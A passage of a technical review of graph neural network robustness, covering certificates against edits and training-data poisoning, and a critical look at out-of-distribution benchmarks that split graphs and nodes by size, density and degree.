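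Robustness is harder to certify against changes to edges than against changes to words, and hardest against added edges. Of the three models compared, GAT is the most robust to feature edits and APPNP is the most robust to structural edits. APPNP makes a prediction from each node's features and then spreads it along the edges. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the three is really robust.

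On Cora-ML, the feature noise tested lowers clean accuracy by at most 2 points. Some noise improves accuracy, perhaps because it works like dropout, a standard technique that hides random inputs during training. Edge noise lowers accuracy more than feature noise does.

The other drawback is the amount of computation. Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so Bojchevski and colleagues classify a million noisy copies and use a lower limit on $p$ that holds with 99% confidence. This takes less than 25 minutes for all test nodes of Cora-ML, or about half a second per node. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, not to the original GCN. Making predictions with the smoothed model takes many passes through the network (they use 1,000) instead of one.

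The method does, however, work with any GNN and on graph-level tasks. Bojchevski and colleagues certified a GIN on MUTAG, and the same procedure would apply to a model with a pooling layer.

### Guarantees against poisoned training data

This kind of smoothing assumes the trained weights are fixed, but a direct proof against poisoning would have to cover every model the attacker could produce by changing the training data.

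Two methods from 2024 derive guarantees by studying infinitely wide networks. With a suitable loss, training such a network is equivalent to training a support vector machine, an older type of classifier whose solution satisfies a known set of equations. Replacing the training step with these equations turns the attacker's problem into one that standard optimisation software can solve. For real networks, the guarantee holds only with high probability and only if the network is wide enough.

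*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) introduced QPCert, the first method to certify GNNs against poisoning of node features. It also covers backdoors, where the attacker edits the test node as well. On two-class versions of Cora-ML and WikiCS with 20 labelled nodes each, all the GNNs had higher certified accuracy than an MLP, even when the attacker could alter every labelled node. QPCert is nearly exact for small changes to the features, but for larger ones there is a gap between what it can certify and what an attack can achieve.

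LabelCert, by Sabanayagam and colleagues, gives exact certificates against flipped training labels. On the two-class Cora-ML, with a budget of 5%, or one flipped label out of 20, certified accuracy is 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for an MLP. With four flips, it is zero for every model.

These figures let the attacker choose a different label to flip for each test node. In reality the attacker poisons the training data once, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also compute a *collective* certificate, which counts how many predictions survive the single worst set of flips. These are the collective certified ratios on 50 test nodes, in percent (SGC is a GCN without the nonlinear function):

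| Model | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 |
| SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| MLP | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 |

With four flips, the node-by-node certificate covers no predictions, while the collective one still covers more than 40% for the GNNs that Sabanayagam and colleagues plot. For the GCN, this share is the same with five flips as with four. They found such plateaus on several datasets and don't know the cause. One possibility, which they don't test, is that a few flips make the model assign nearly every node to one class. In a two-class task, that would leave roughly half of the predictions unchanged.

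### Splitting the training data

The exact method can handle only a few dozen labels. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, use a cheaper idea from image recognition. They divide the training edges (or labels) into $k$ groups, train a separate model on each group, and let the models vote. Each edge's group depends only on the features of the two nodes it joins, so adding or deleting one edge affects one group and changes at most one vote. If the leading class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction survives

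$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

edits, apart from a small adjustment for ties. A lead of 501 to 200 is safe against 150 edits. No split into $k$ groups can certify more than $k/2$, so larger guarantees require more groups.

Graphs have too few edges and labels for this to work directly. Splitting Cora-ML's edges into 800 groups leaves about ten per group for 2,810 documents. With its 843 training labels split into 80 groups, each model gets about ten labels for seven classes, and the accuracy of the vote falls to about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single GCN. The 2026 method, ST-GPA, therefore enlarges each model's group. It spreads the known labels along the edges, adds the model's most confident predictions as labels, and links nodes that the model confidently places in the same class. This raises clean accuracy to between 70% and 80% in most experiments.

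On the two-class Cora-ML, ST-GPA has a lower certified accuracy than LabelCert with 5% of labels flipped (66.5% against 68.7%), but a higher one with 10% flipped (36.2% against 32.6%). LabelCert's certificate is exact, but it applies to a single infinitely wide GNN. ST-GPA certifies a vote among many small GNNs, which can be more robust.

For edge edits, the MLP sets the minimum standard. Its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every budget, so a certificate for a GNN is useful only where it exceeds that figure. PGNNCert, a certificate from 2025, stays below it on all the datasets on which Gosch, Chen and colleagues reran it. The clean accuracies show how little room there is:

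| Dataset | MLP | GCN | APPNP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora-ML | 74.0 | 78.8 | 85.1 |
| Citeseer | 70.4 | 67.5 | 72.3 |
| Cora | 67.8 | 76.2 | 83.4 |
| Pubmed | 73.1 | 83.7 | 87.5 |

On Citeseer, the MLP outperforms the GCN even on the unedited graph. ST-GPA outperforms the MLP, but its clean accuracy under edge partitioning is typically around 76%, so its advantage on Cora-ML and Pubmed is a few points at most.

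ST-GPA also depends on homophily, because it adds edges between nodes that seem to share a class. On synthetic graphs it starts to help when about 60% of edges join nodes of the same class. Its edge certificate doesn't scale to ogbn-arxiv, where it takes 68 seconds per group even with a modest number of added edges, or about 15 hours for 800 groups. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* describes certificates in general as limited to restricted attack models and modest budgets, which fits these results.

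Nobody has yet designed a poisoning attack for these voting ensembles, so it isn't known how far the true worst case lies above the guarantee. Gosch, Chen and colleagues tried edits computed against an ordinary GCN, and these did little damage to the vote.

### A bound on expected robustness

Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, ask how *likely* a damaging edit is. They define a model's vulnerability as the probability that a random edit of size at most $\epsilon$ moves the output by more than a threshold $\sigma$. For feature edits to a GCN with $L$ layers, they prove that this probability is at most

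$$\gamma=\frac{\epsilon\,\hat w}{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_\infty$$

where $\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_\infty$ measures how strongly layer $i$ can amplify its input, and $\hat w$ is the largest weighted count of walks of length $L-1$ from any node. If two layers each have norm 2, $\hat w=1.5$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, the bound is 0.6. Dense graphs have more walks along which an edit can spread, so their bound is weaker.

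The bound is less of an average than its name suggests, because Abbahaddou and colleagues derive it from the layers' sensitivity to their input, and a sensitivity limit normally holds for every edit of size $\epsilon$. If this one does, $\gamma<1$ means that no such edit can move the output past $\sigma$, so the true probability of that happening is zero. When $\gamma$ is 1 or more, the bound rules out nothing, much like the information-loss bound for masked features.

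The formula does suggest a defence. Their model GCORN keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which limits how much each layer amplifies changes. These are accuracies on Cora after feature attacks, in percent:

| Attack | GCN | GCORN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise, strength 0.5 | 68.4 | 77.1 |
| Random noise, strength 1.0 | 41.7 | 57.6 |
| PGD | 54.1 | 71.1 |
| Nettack | 60.9 | 68.3 |

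On ogbn-arxiv the gain under PGD is only 0.6 points. GCORN also did best in 8 of 12 tests with structural attacks, although GNNGuard beat it by 13 points under Metattack on Pubmed. These results don't guarantee robustness to other attacks, but Abbahaddou and colleagues also applied randomised smoothing to both models on Cora, and GCORN had the higher certified accuracy at every feature budget they tried.

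### When the edit changes the right answer

All these guarantees treat an unchanged prediction as the correct outcome. That is reasonable only if the edits don't change the true label, and counting the edits can't establish that. Suppose a document cites two papers on genetics. With four edits, an attacker can delete both citations and add two to papers on neural networks. If citations are evidence of a document's subject, the best prediction may have changed.

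*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) measured how often edits can change a node's true label. It used synthetic graphs with a known generating process, so the true label is known after every edit. When the number of edits allowed was the node's degree plus two, the true label could change for 99.4% of target nodes in one configuration. Smaller budgets also produced many such cases. The paper calls a model over-robust if it keeps its prediction after the true label has changed.

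The 21 deletions in the smoothing example are several times the number of neighbours the average Cora-ML document has, so a model with that guarantee has to give the same answer with or without the document's citations. In a molecule, deleting even one bond produces a different compound, whose toxicity may differ from the original's.

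## Splitting datasets by graph size and density

Researchers use sorted splits to test how models handle larger changes than those covered by attacks and certificates, which consider a few edge edits to one graph. For example, a model trained on molecules with 20 atoms may have to classify molecules with 60. To make a sorted split, researchers order the graphs in a real dataset by some property, such as the number of nodes, then train on one end of the order and test on the other. Every test graph is real, but anything else that varies with the property, which can include the labels, also changes between training and test.

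### The pooling benchmark's splits

Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark also tested pooling layers under random edits, train on the half of the graphs with the fewest nodes, test on the fifth with the most, and use the rest for validation. They split by density the same way, training on the least dense half and testing on the densest fifth. For the size split, they reused data that Bevilacqua, Zhou and Ribeiro (2021) prepared for *Size-Invariant Graph Representations for Graph Classification Extrapolations*.

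The main results cover NCI1, the dataset of chemical compounds, and D&D, a set of 1,178 proteins classified as enzymes or non-enzymes. In D&D, nodes are amino acids and edges join those that are close together. The table shows the average published scores for the node-dropping methods and for six clustering methods. It leaves out ParsPool, which the paper lists as a clustering method in some tables and as a node-dropping one in others.

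| Split | Micro-F1: dropping | Micro-F1: clustering | Macro-F1: dropping | Macro-F1: clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D&D, size | 73.9 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| D&D, density | 46.8 | 86.2 | 43.0 | 48.7 |
| NCI1, size | 28.4 | 35.3 | 27.1 | 30.6 |
| NCI1, density | 53.3 | 69.4 | 50.8 | 50.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that clustering layers generalise better than node-dropping layers. The micro-F1 scores seem to support this, especially on D&D under density shift, where clustering leads by 39 points. Measured by macro-F1, clustering has a much smaller lead there, and no lead on NCI1 under density shift.

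### Models that always give the same answer

Three clustering methods (MincutPool, HoscPool and JustBalancePool) all have a micro-F1 of 87.39 and a macro-F1 of 46.63 on D&D under density shift. A model that predicted the majority class for every graph would get the same scores.

Suppose a two-class model always predicts the class that makes up a share $p$ of the $n$ test graphs. For that class it has $pn$ true positives, $(1-p)n$ false positives and no false negatives, so the F1 score is

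$$\frac{2pn}{2pn+(1-p)n}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The other class has no true positives and an F1 score of zero, which gives

$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac{p}{1+p}$$

With $p=0.8739$ this gives 0.4663, which matches the published score to the last digit.

The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because $p/(1+p)$ is also the lowest macro-F1 that any two-class model with accuracy $p$ can have. Suppose the model classifies $t_1$ graphs of one class and $t_2$ of the other correctly, and makes $e$ errors. Each error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so the F1 scores are $2t_1/(2t_1+e)$ and $2t_2/(2t_2+e)$. For a fixed number of correct answers, their sum is smallest when all the correct answers are in one class. The three methods therefore misclassified every graph of the rarer class.

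DiffPool does barely better, with a macro-F1 of 47.44 when the lowest possible at its accuracy is 46.38. Guessing each graph's class by coin toss would give a macro-F1 of about 42 with these class shares, so the clustering average of 48.7 is not impressive either. Part of clustering's lead over node dropping comes from two node-dropping methods that failed, TopKPool and GSAPool, whose micro-F1 scores have standard deviations of 15 and 21 points. Without them, the node-dropping average rises from 43.0 to 47.6.

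On NCI1 under size shift, clustering methods have a higher average macro-F1 than node-dropping methods only because of DMoNPool. It scores 64.3, far above every other method of either kind. The other five clustering methods average 23.9, below the node-dropping average of 27.1.

### The two families seem to have different test sets

Another problem with the D&D comparison is that the node-dropping and clustering methods appear to have been tested on different numbers of graphs. Under size shift, the scores of all eight node-dropping methods are whole multiples of 1/354, which fits three runs on 118 test graphs, while the scores of the six clustering methods are multiples of 1/333, which fits three runs on 111. Under density shift, the scores fit five runs on 177 graphs for node dropping and five runs on 111 for clustering.

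A tenth of D&D is 118 graphs, and a tenth of PROTEINS, another dataset in the benchmark, is 111. The clustering scores may come from PROTEINS by mistake. The scores alone can't prove this, but they show that the two families were not tested on the same graphs, so their D&D results aren't comparable.

On NCI1 under size shift, the scores of all the methods are consistent with a test set of 412 graphs. That is a tenth of the dataset, while the paper describes a fifth, so the data from Bevilacqua and colleagues may use a stricter cut-off. MincutPool and JustBalancePool also have identical scores and standard deviations on NCI1 under density shift. Constant predictions can't explain this match, because the macro-F1 of 50.31 is well above the minimum possible at that accuracy.

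The fairest support for clustering comes from IMDB-B, a dataset of 1,000 networks of actors who appeared in the same films. Clustering methods have a higher average macro-F1 than node-dropping methods on this dataset, by 3.3 points under size shift and 1.0 point under density shift, yet Wang and colleagues describe node dropping as the better family here. As in the noise tests, there is no control without pooling.

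### Label shift in the size splits

Under size shift, most methods classify 20% to 28% of the NCI1 test graphs correctly, which is far worse than guessing in a two-class task.

The formula for constant predictions helps explain this. On NCI109, a similar dataset of compounds, DiffPool has a micro-F1 of 21.38 and a macro-F1 of 17.61 under size shift. Since $0.2138/1.2138=0.1761$, it must have predicted the same class for every test graph, and that class makes up 21.4% of them. On NCI1, DiffPool's scores are 19.50 and 16.63, close to the minimum of 16.32, so the class it nearly always predicts makes up about a fifth of those test graphs too.

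A model that predicts only one class usually does so because that class was common in training. The two classes in NCI1 are almost equally large overall, but one makes up only a fifth of the largest compounds. Class shares evidently differ between small and large compounds, so splitting by size changes the class balance as well as the graphs.

A change in class shares between training and test is a *label shift*. (In the strict definition the graphs within each class must also keep the same distribution, which isn't true here because their sizes change.) Suppose class A makes up 60% of the training graphs and 20% of the test graphs, and the model gives a test graph a 75% probability of class A, or odds of 3 to 1. Under a strict label shift, the corrected odds are

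$$\frac{3}{1}\times\frac{0.2/0.6}{0.8/0.4}=\frac12$$

so the probability of class A should be 33%, and the prediction should change. A model can thus recognise the same patterns as before and still give many wrong answers, because its cut-off between the classes suits the training data.

Label shift can raise a model's score as well as lower it. On NCI109 under size shift, AsymCheegerCutPool and DMoNPool have the highest micro-F1 scores, at 79.2 and 79.4, but always predicting the more common class would give 78.6. A score in these tests, high or low, therefore doesn't prove whether a model can process large graphs. Researchers could separate the effects of label shift and graph size by reporting the class shares and choosing test graphs so that the shares match those in training.

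### In molecules, density is size in reverse

A graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges has density

$$\frac{2m}{n(n-1)}$$

In a molecule the number of bonds is close to the number of atoms, so the density is roughly $2/n$. A compound with 15 atoms and 16 bonds has a density of 0.152, and one with 50 atoms and 54 bonds has a density of 0.044. Sorting molecules by density therefore nearly reverses their order by size. In the density split of NCI1, models train mostly on large compounds and are tested mostly on small ones.

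Larger proteins also have lower densities. A graph's density equals its average degree divided by $n-1$, and an amino acid has room for only a few close neighbours (about five on average in D&D), however large the protein is. The size and density tests on these datasets therefore measure generalisation along almost the same scale in opposite directions, with different class proportions at each end, so they are not evidence about two separate properties.

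Actor networks are different, because a network of 20 people can have 40 edges or 190. For IMDB-B, Wang and colleagues report average densities of 0.66 in the training set, 1.11 in the validation set and 1.74 in the test set, but a graph without repeated edges can't have a density above 1. They don't give their formula, but the likely cause is that graph software usually stores each undirected edge twice, once in each direction. Using the stored count as $m$ would double every density.

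The dataset's other statistics fit this explanation. The average IMDB-B graph has 19.77 nodes and 96.53 edges, so a typical density is about 0.52. Halving the three reported densities and averaging them, weighted by set size, gives 0.50. For NCI1, halving gives densities of 0.061, 0.096 and 0.139, which correspond to compounds of roughly 33, 21 and 14 atoms. These sizes are plausible for a dataset with an average of 30. Without halving, even the training compounds would have only about 16 atoms. The doubling doesn't affect the results because it doesn't change how the graphs rank by density.

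### How GOOD builds its shifts

*GOOD*, a benchmark by Gui and colleagues, contains 11 datasets, six of them for graph-level tasks. For each dataset, Gui and colleagues choose one or two properties that should not determine the label, such as the size of a molecule or the length of a sentence. Each of the 17 combinations of dataset and property has three splits, one with covariate shift, one with concept shift and one with no shift, for a total of 51.

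For covariate shift in real data, they sort the graphs by the property and divide them into *domains*, or ranges of similar values. Training, validation and test sets get different domains. The pooling benchmark uses the same idea, though the direction can differ. In GOOD-HIV, where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication, the training molecules average 27.9 atoms and the test molecules 12.1, according to *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* (Zeng and Gan, 2025). Models must therefore generalise from large graphs to small ones.

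Concept shift requires a different procedure because the relation between property and label has to change. Gui and colleagues accept each graph with a probability that depends on its domain and label. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 active and 1,000 inactive small molecules. If 10% of the active ones and 90% of the inactive ones go into the training set, small molecules in training are mostly inactive. In a test set made from the remaining 900 active and 100 inactive molecules, small molecules are mostly active. For regression and tasks with many classes, Gui and colleagues first group the labels into high and low.

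Here too, concept shift comes with some covariate shift. In the concept-shift version of GOOD-HIV, molecules average 31.2 atoms in training and 19.4 in testing, according to Zeng and Gan's figures.

The covariate version, by contrast, requires that graph size carry no information about the label. For molecules this is an assumption, and it fails on NCI109.

### ID and OOD validation

During training, researchers save several copies of a model and keep the one that does best on a validation set. *GOOD* has two validation sets, an ID set from the same domains as the training data and an OOD set from other domains. In GOOD-HIV under covariate shift, the OOD validation molecules have 15.5 atoms on average, which is between the averages for the training and test molecules. There are also separate ID and OOD test sets, so every shifted split has five parts. The size split of GOOD-HIV has 26,169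 training graphs, 4,112 in each of the two ID sets, 2,773 for OOD validation and 3,961 for the OOD test.

These results come from ordinary training, which minimises average error on the training data. The model is a GIN with a virtual node, an extra node linked to all the others so that information can cross the graph quickly.

| Dataset and shift | ID test | OOD test, ID validation | OOD test, OOD validation |
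| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIV, size, covariate (AUROC) | 83.7 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| HIV, size, concept | 88.1 | 44.8 | 63.3 |
| PCBA, size, covariate (average precision) | 34.3 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| PCBA, size, concept | 32.5 | 14.8 | 15.4 |
| ZINC, size, covariate (error, lower is better) | 0.120 | 0.257 | 0.243 |
| ZINC, size, concept | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| SST2, length, covariate (accuracy) | 89.8 | 77.8 | 81.3 |
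| SST2, length, concept | 94.4 | 67.3 | 72.4 |

The task in PCBA is to make 128 yes-or-no predictions about each molecule's biological activity, and in ZINC it is to predict a measure of solubility. SST2 consists of sentences turned into grammar trees, with words as nodes, and the task is to classify each sentence's sentiment as positive or negative.

Performance drops on all eight splits, but by different amounts. The error on ZINC doubles under covariate shift but rises by only 7% under concept shift. On HIV, AUROC falls from 83.7 ID to about 60, and random guessing would score 50. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off or on class proportions, so this drop can't come just from a change in the share of active molecules. PCBA is scored by average precision, which does depend on the share of positive cases, and that share is only 1.4% overall. If active molecules are rarer among small ones, part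 of the drop on PCBA comes from label shift.

Gui and colleagues' version without a shift can't show whether small molecules are simply harder to classify, because its test set contains molecules of all sizes. A better control would be to train and test only on small molecules.

The choice of validation set matters most under concept shift. On HIV, switching from ID to OOD validation raises the OOD score from 44.8, which is worse than guessing, to 63.3. This is probably because ID validation favours checkpoints that use the relation between size and label, which still holds in the ID data. OOD validation can reveal that the relation has changed.

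OOD validation makes the test easier, however, because it requires labelled data from outside the training domains. Someone who expects to work with larger molecules later but has no labelled examples of them can't use it. The two procedures test models under different conditions, so comparing their scores directly can lead researchers to mistake a better validation set for a better model.

### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

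Gui and colleagues compare ordinary training with seven methods for graph-level tasks that aim to improve OOD performance:

- IRM looks for features that work with the same final classifier in all groups of training data.
- VREx reduces differences in error between groups, and GroupDRO concentrates on the group with the highest error.
- DANN and Deep Coral make the internal representations of different groups look alike.
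- Mixup trains on blends of graph representations.
- DIR looks for the part of each graph that determines the label and combines it with the remaining parts of other graphs.

The groups are sets of training graphs with similar sizes. These are the OOD scores with OOD validation:

| Split | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIV, covariate | 59.9 | 60.1 (Deep Coral) | 57.1 (DIR) |
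| PCBA, covariate | 17.9 | 18.1 (IRM) | 16.6 (DIR) |
| ZINC, covariate (error) | 0.243 | 0.238 (VREx) | 0.548 (DIR) |
| SST2, covariate | 81.3 | 81.4 (GroupDRO) | 77.7 (DIR) |
| HIV, concept | 63.3 | 72.6 (DIR) | 59.9 (IRM) |
| PCBA, concept | 15.4 | 16.9 (DIR) | 13.4 (Mixup) |
| ZINC, concept (error) | 0.140 | 0.134 (DANN) | 0.287 (DIR) |
| SST2, concept | 72.4 | 77.5 (IRM) | 68.8 (DIR) |

Under covariate shift, the specialised methods don't help. A different method comes first on each of the four datasets, always by a tiny margin. On HIV, the margin is smaller than chance alone would give. If each score had a standard error of 0.75, the best of seven equally good methods would beat their average by about a point.

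The gains under concept shift are larger. DIR adds 9 points on HIV, though its ID score is 9 points lower than that of ordinary training, and IRM adds 5 points on SST2. A likely reason is that a model facing concept shift has to stop relying on a relation that no longer holds, which variation between the training groups can help identify. Covariate shift instead requires the model to process graph sizes absent from the training data, and learning to ignore a relation doesn't train it to do that.

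DIR's errors on ZINC are consistent with a wider problem in regression. In *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression*, Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025) found that methods which look for the causal part of a graph do worse than ordinary training when transferred directly from classification. Some of these methods need discrete classes, which regression doesn't have. Many also assume that the rest of the graph contains no information about the answer. Yin and colleagues consider this unrealistic because, for example, molecular weight correlates strongly with toxicity without causing it. Their method lets the model predict the answer from the non-causal part too, so it doesn't have to attribute all the useful information to the causal part.

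### Generating graphs the training set lacks

If a model has never seen certain kinds of graph, one remedy is to generate some. Wang, Chang and Lin (2024), in *Mitigating Graph Covariate Shift via Score-Based Out-of-Distribution Augmentation*, do this with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic graphs. Their method, OODA, samples a graph $G$ with label $y$ in proportion to

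$$p(G,y)^{\,1-\sqrt\lambda}$$

where $p$ is the training distribution and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ the samples resemble the training data. At $\lambda=0.25$ the exponent is 0.5, so a graph that was 100 times rarer than another becomes only 10 times rarer. A classifier steers the sampling towards graphs that still have the intended label. The final model then trains on the original and generated graphs together.

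On GOOD-HIV under size shift, OODA scores 66.5, compared with 59.9 for ordinary training. This is the largest gain that any of these papers reports on that split, but it closes only about a quarter of the gap to the in-distribution score of 83.7. On SST2, accuracy rises from 81.3 to 82.7. It falls to 78.9 when the unusual graphs are generated without steering them towards a label, so the steering is essential to the gain.

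The same experiments confirm that most other methods do not improve on ordinary training. Of 15 specialised methods that Wang, Chang and Lin test, ten score lower than ordinary training on HIV and eleven on SST2. The second-best result on SST2 comes from hiding random node features during training, which is much simpler than most of the alternatives. Small differences between methods call for caution, because the same method can score differently across studies. DANN scores 62.4 on the HIV size split in this comparison and 58.7 in Gui and colleagues' results.

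Zeng and Gan get similar results on other molecular datasets. Their method, MPAIACL, is designed to separate the part of a graph that determines the label from the part that varies. It then alters the varying part and pushes the representations of the two parts away from each other. On a size split of Molbbbp, which has 2,039 molecules, they report a 4.5% improvement over ordinary training. AIA, the method they build on, gains 2.7%, while several others do worse than ordinary training, including CIGA (−12.3%) and GALA (−9.4%). The test set has only 203 molecules, so differences of a few points could be noise.

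OODA and MPAIACL both outperform the methods they are compared with in papers by their developers. An independent comparison that tunes every method equally would better show whether either one reliably beats ordinary training.

### Graph transformers and longer sentences

Changing the architecture may help more than changing the training method. In a graph transformer, each node can use learned weights to combine information from all other nodes, not just its neighbours. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (Niv and Rabin, 2025) compares three architectures on parts of *GOOD*: a GIN with a virtual node, a pure transformer, and GPS, a hybrid of message passing and attention. Niv and Rabin give the models similar numbers of parameters and use ID validation, arguing that OOD data are rarely available in practice.

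Their only test of size shift on real data is SST2, where sentence length changes:

| Architecture | ID accuracy, ordinary training | OOD accuracy, ordinary training | Best OOD accuracy with a specialised method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GIN with virtual node | 89.8 | 69.6 | 77.6 (DANN) |
| Pure transformer | 86.2 | 78.2 | 79.5 (DANN) |
| GPS | 86.6 | 80.9 | 81.1 (Coral) |

Under ordinary training, GPS scores 11 points higher than the GIN out of distribution, despite a lower in-distribution score. The choice of training method hardly matters for GPS, as only one of the six specialised methods improves on ordinary training, by 0.2 points. Five of the six improve the GIN's score, including DANN, which adds 8 points.

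But the GIN's baseline is suspiciously weak. Gui and colleagues report 77.8 for the same kind of model on the same split, also with ordinary training and ID validation. That is slightly better than Niv and Rabin's best specialised result for the GIN, and it cuts GPS's advantage from 11 points to 3. With OOD validation, Gui and colleagues' GIN reaches 81.3, slightly above GPS with ID validation. Whether GPS would also gain from OOD validation is unknown. The pure transformer and GPS may well cope better with longer sentences, but the evidence is from one dataset of grammar trees, and Niv and Rabin did not test either model on the size splits for molecules.

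## Splitting nodes by degree and local structure

Researchers also make sorted splits for node-level tasks, ranking the nodes of a single graph by a structural property such as degree. These splits resemble situations where labels are easiest to get for prominent nodes. For example, a bank might investigate its best-connected accounts first, then apply a model trained on those accounts to ones with only one or two links.

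### Training and test nodes share one graph

When researchers split a set of molecules by size, they leave the test molecules out of training. A node split usually hides only the test nodes' labels, as in the standard split of Cora, a citation graph. Gui and colleagues, for instance, keep the graph whole and use masks to mark which nodes belong to which set. During training, a GCN therefore still passes the test nodes' features along the edges. With two layers on Cora, the words of test documents within two citations of a training document influence the learned weights.

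This may be one reason Wang and colleagues found smaller drops for node splits than for graph splits. They instead suggest that the drops are smaller because node-level tasks rely mostly on local information.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CGRL* that node classification is especially exposed to distribution shift, because a shift changes how the model forms each node's representation as well as the input. For example, a change in a node's degree changes the weights a GCN layer uses to combine the node with its neighbours. If a split gives each training document six neighbours and each test document one, the model learns from blends of seven documents but has to classify blends of two.

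### Degree splits in three benchmarks

| | Pooling benchmark | GOOD | GRL-Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training nodes | the 50% with the highest degree | 41% of nodes, from the best-connected 60% or so | from the 60% with the highest degree |
| OOD validation | middle 25% | next 19% (Cora) or 27% (arXiv) | next 20% |
| OOD test | lowest 25% | lowest 19% (Cora) or 12% (arXiv) | lowest 20% |
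| ID test | none | 10% of nodes | yes |
| Metric | micro-F1 and macro-F1 | ID and OOD accuracy | drop in accuracy |

All three benchmarks appear to train on well-connected nodes. For GOOD, this is based on Guo and colleagues, who say their own rule matches GOOD's. The arXiv scores are also consistent with it. Ordinary training scores 77.5% on the ID test nodes but 73.0% on a random sample of all nodes, which would be odd if the ID nodes were poorly connected.

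GOOD's shares are uneven, probably because nodes of equal degree stay in the same set. The pooling benchmark divides such ties instead. On Pubmed, every test document has exactly one neighbour, but so do at least 84% of the validation documents. (The paper lists these degrees under Citeseer, but they add up to Pubmed's edge count.)

### The pooling benchmark's degree and closeness splits

On Cora, the training documents have an average degree of 5.94, the validation documents 2.42 and the test documents 1.28. TopKPool's micro-F1 on the test documents is 83.65.

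Wang and colleagues also split nodes by *closeness*, the reciprocal of the sum of a node's distances to all other nodes. In a path of five nodes, the middle one has distances of 2, 1, 1 and 2, so its closeness is 1/6, while a node at either end has a closeness of 1/10. The model is trained on the half of the nodes with the lowest closeness and tested on the quarter with the highest, so it has to generalise from peripheral nodes to central ones.

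These are TopKPool's micro-F1 scores, which equal accuracy here:

| Network | Random split | Degree split | Closeness split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 88.91 | 83.65 | 83.21 |
| Citeseer | 77.56 | 67.27 | 72.28 |
| Pubmed | 86.13 | 81.66 | 85.66 |

The gaps between the columns overstate the effect of the shift. The random split uses five-fold cross-validation, which leaves up to 80% of the nodes for training, while the sorted splits train on 50%. A random split that also trained on 50% of the nodes would be a fairer baseline.

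The choice of pooling layer again makes little difference. On Cora's degree split, the nine methods score between 83.2 and 84.2. The test set has 677 documents, so the standard error of a single score is about 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues name HGPSLPool and PANPool as the best methods, but their lead is too small to guide a choice. All nine methods drop nodes, so the test provides no evidence about clustering layers.

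### Web pages with a degree of zero

For the three networks of university web pages, the test pages have an average degree of exactly 0. If those pages really had no links, a GCN would classify each one from its own words alone, and the test would measure how well a model trained on pages with more than three links each classifies pages with none.

However, the pages do have links, since all three networks have a finite diameter, which is impossible if any page is isolated. The reported degrees add up to the number of links in each dataset (298 for Cornell, 325 for Texas and 515 for Wisconsin), so each link is counted at only one end. If the count covers incoming links, and messages travel in the direction of the links, the test pages receive no messages and the test does measure prediction from a page's own features. If it covers outgoing links, the test pages still receive messages from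 other pages.

TopKPool scores 34.07 on Cornell, 40.74 on Texas and 26.88 on Wisconsin under this split. The Cornell scores are consistent with a test set of 45 pages, which would give a standard error of about 7 points.

Under the closeness split, the micro-F1 scores on Texas are misleadingly high. GSAPool has a micro-F1 of 62.22, or 28 correct pages out of 45, but a macro-F1 of 19.44. If all 28 correct pages belong to one class, and the model wrongly assigns 16 other pages to that class and misses none of its own, the F1 score for that class is $56/72=0.778$. Averaging this with zeros for three other classes gives 0.1944, which matches the reported macro-F1. The model apparently recognises only the most common kind of page. The other eight methods also have macro-F1 scores between 19.2 and 19.8.

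### Degree shift in GOOD

GOOD-Cora is a larger version of Cora, with 19,793 publications in 70 classes. Ordinary training gives these accuracies on the degree splits, with OOD validation for the OOD scores:

| Dataset and shift | ID test | OOD test | Random split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora, covariate | 72.3 | 56.3 | 69.4 |
| Cora, concept | 68.7 | 60.5 | 69.4 |
| arXiv, covariate | 77.5 | 58.9 | 73.0 |
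| arXiv, concept | 75.3 | 63.0 | 73.0 |

Covariate shift lowers accuracy by 16 points on Cora and 19 on arXiv. Specialised training methods recover little of this loss. The best method on Cora, a version of Mixup that blends the representations of nodes and their neighbours, reaches 58.2% under covariate shift and 63.7% under concept shift. On arXiv, the same method does worse than ordinary training under both shifts.

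Lu and colleagues describe a symptom of degree shift during training. On the smaller Cora network, they train on high-degree documents, treat low-degree ones as OOD, and track the mutual information between the model's representations and the true labels. The mutual information rises and then settles when there is no shift, but it keeps oscillating under the shift, both for a GCN and for CaNet, a method designed to handle distribution shift.

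Their own method, CGRL, tries to separate the part of a node's representation shared with its class from the part that comes from neighbours in other classes. They report that it outperforms strong baselines under several kinds of shift, on datasets including GOOD-Cora and two other node-level datasets from GOOD.

On GOOD-Cora under covariate shift, choosing the checkpoint by OOD instead of ID validation raises ordinary training's OOD accuracy only from 55.8% to 56.3%. The choice should matter more if OOD performance oscillates during training, so the oscillation may be a weaker guide to final accuracy than the curves suggest.

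### Degree shift in GRL-Safety

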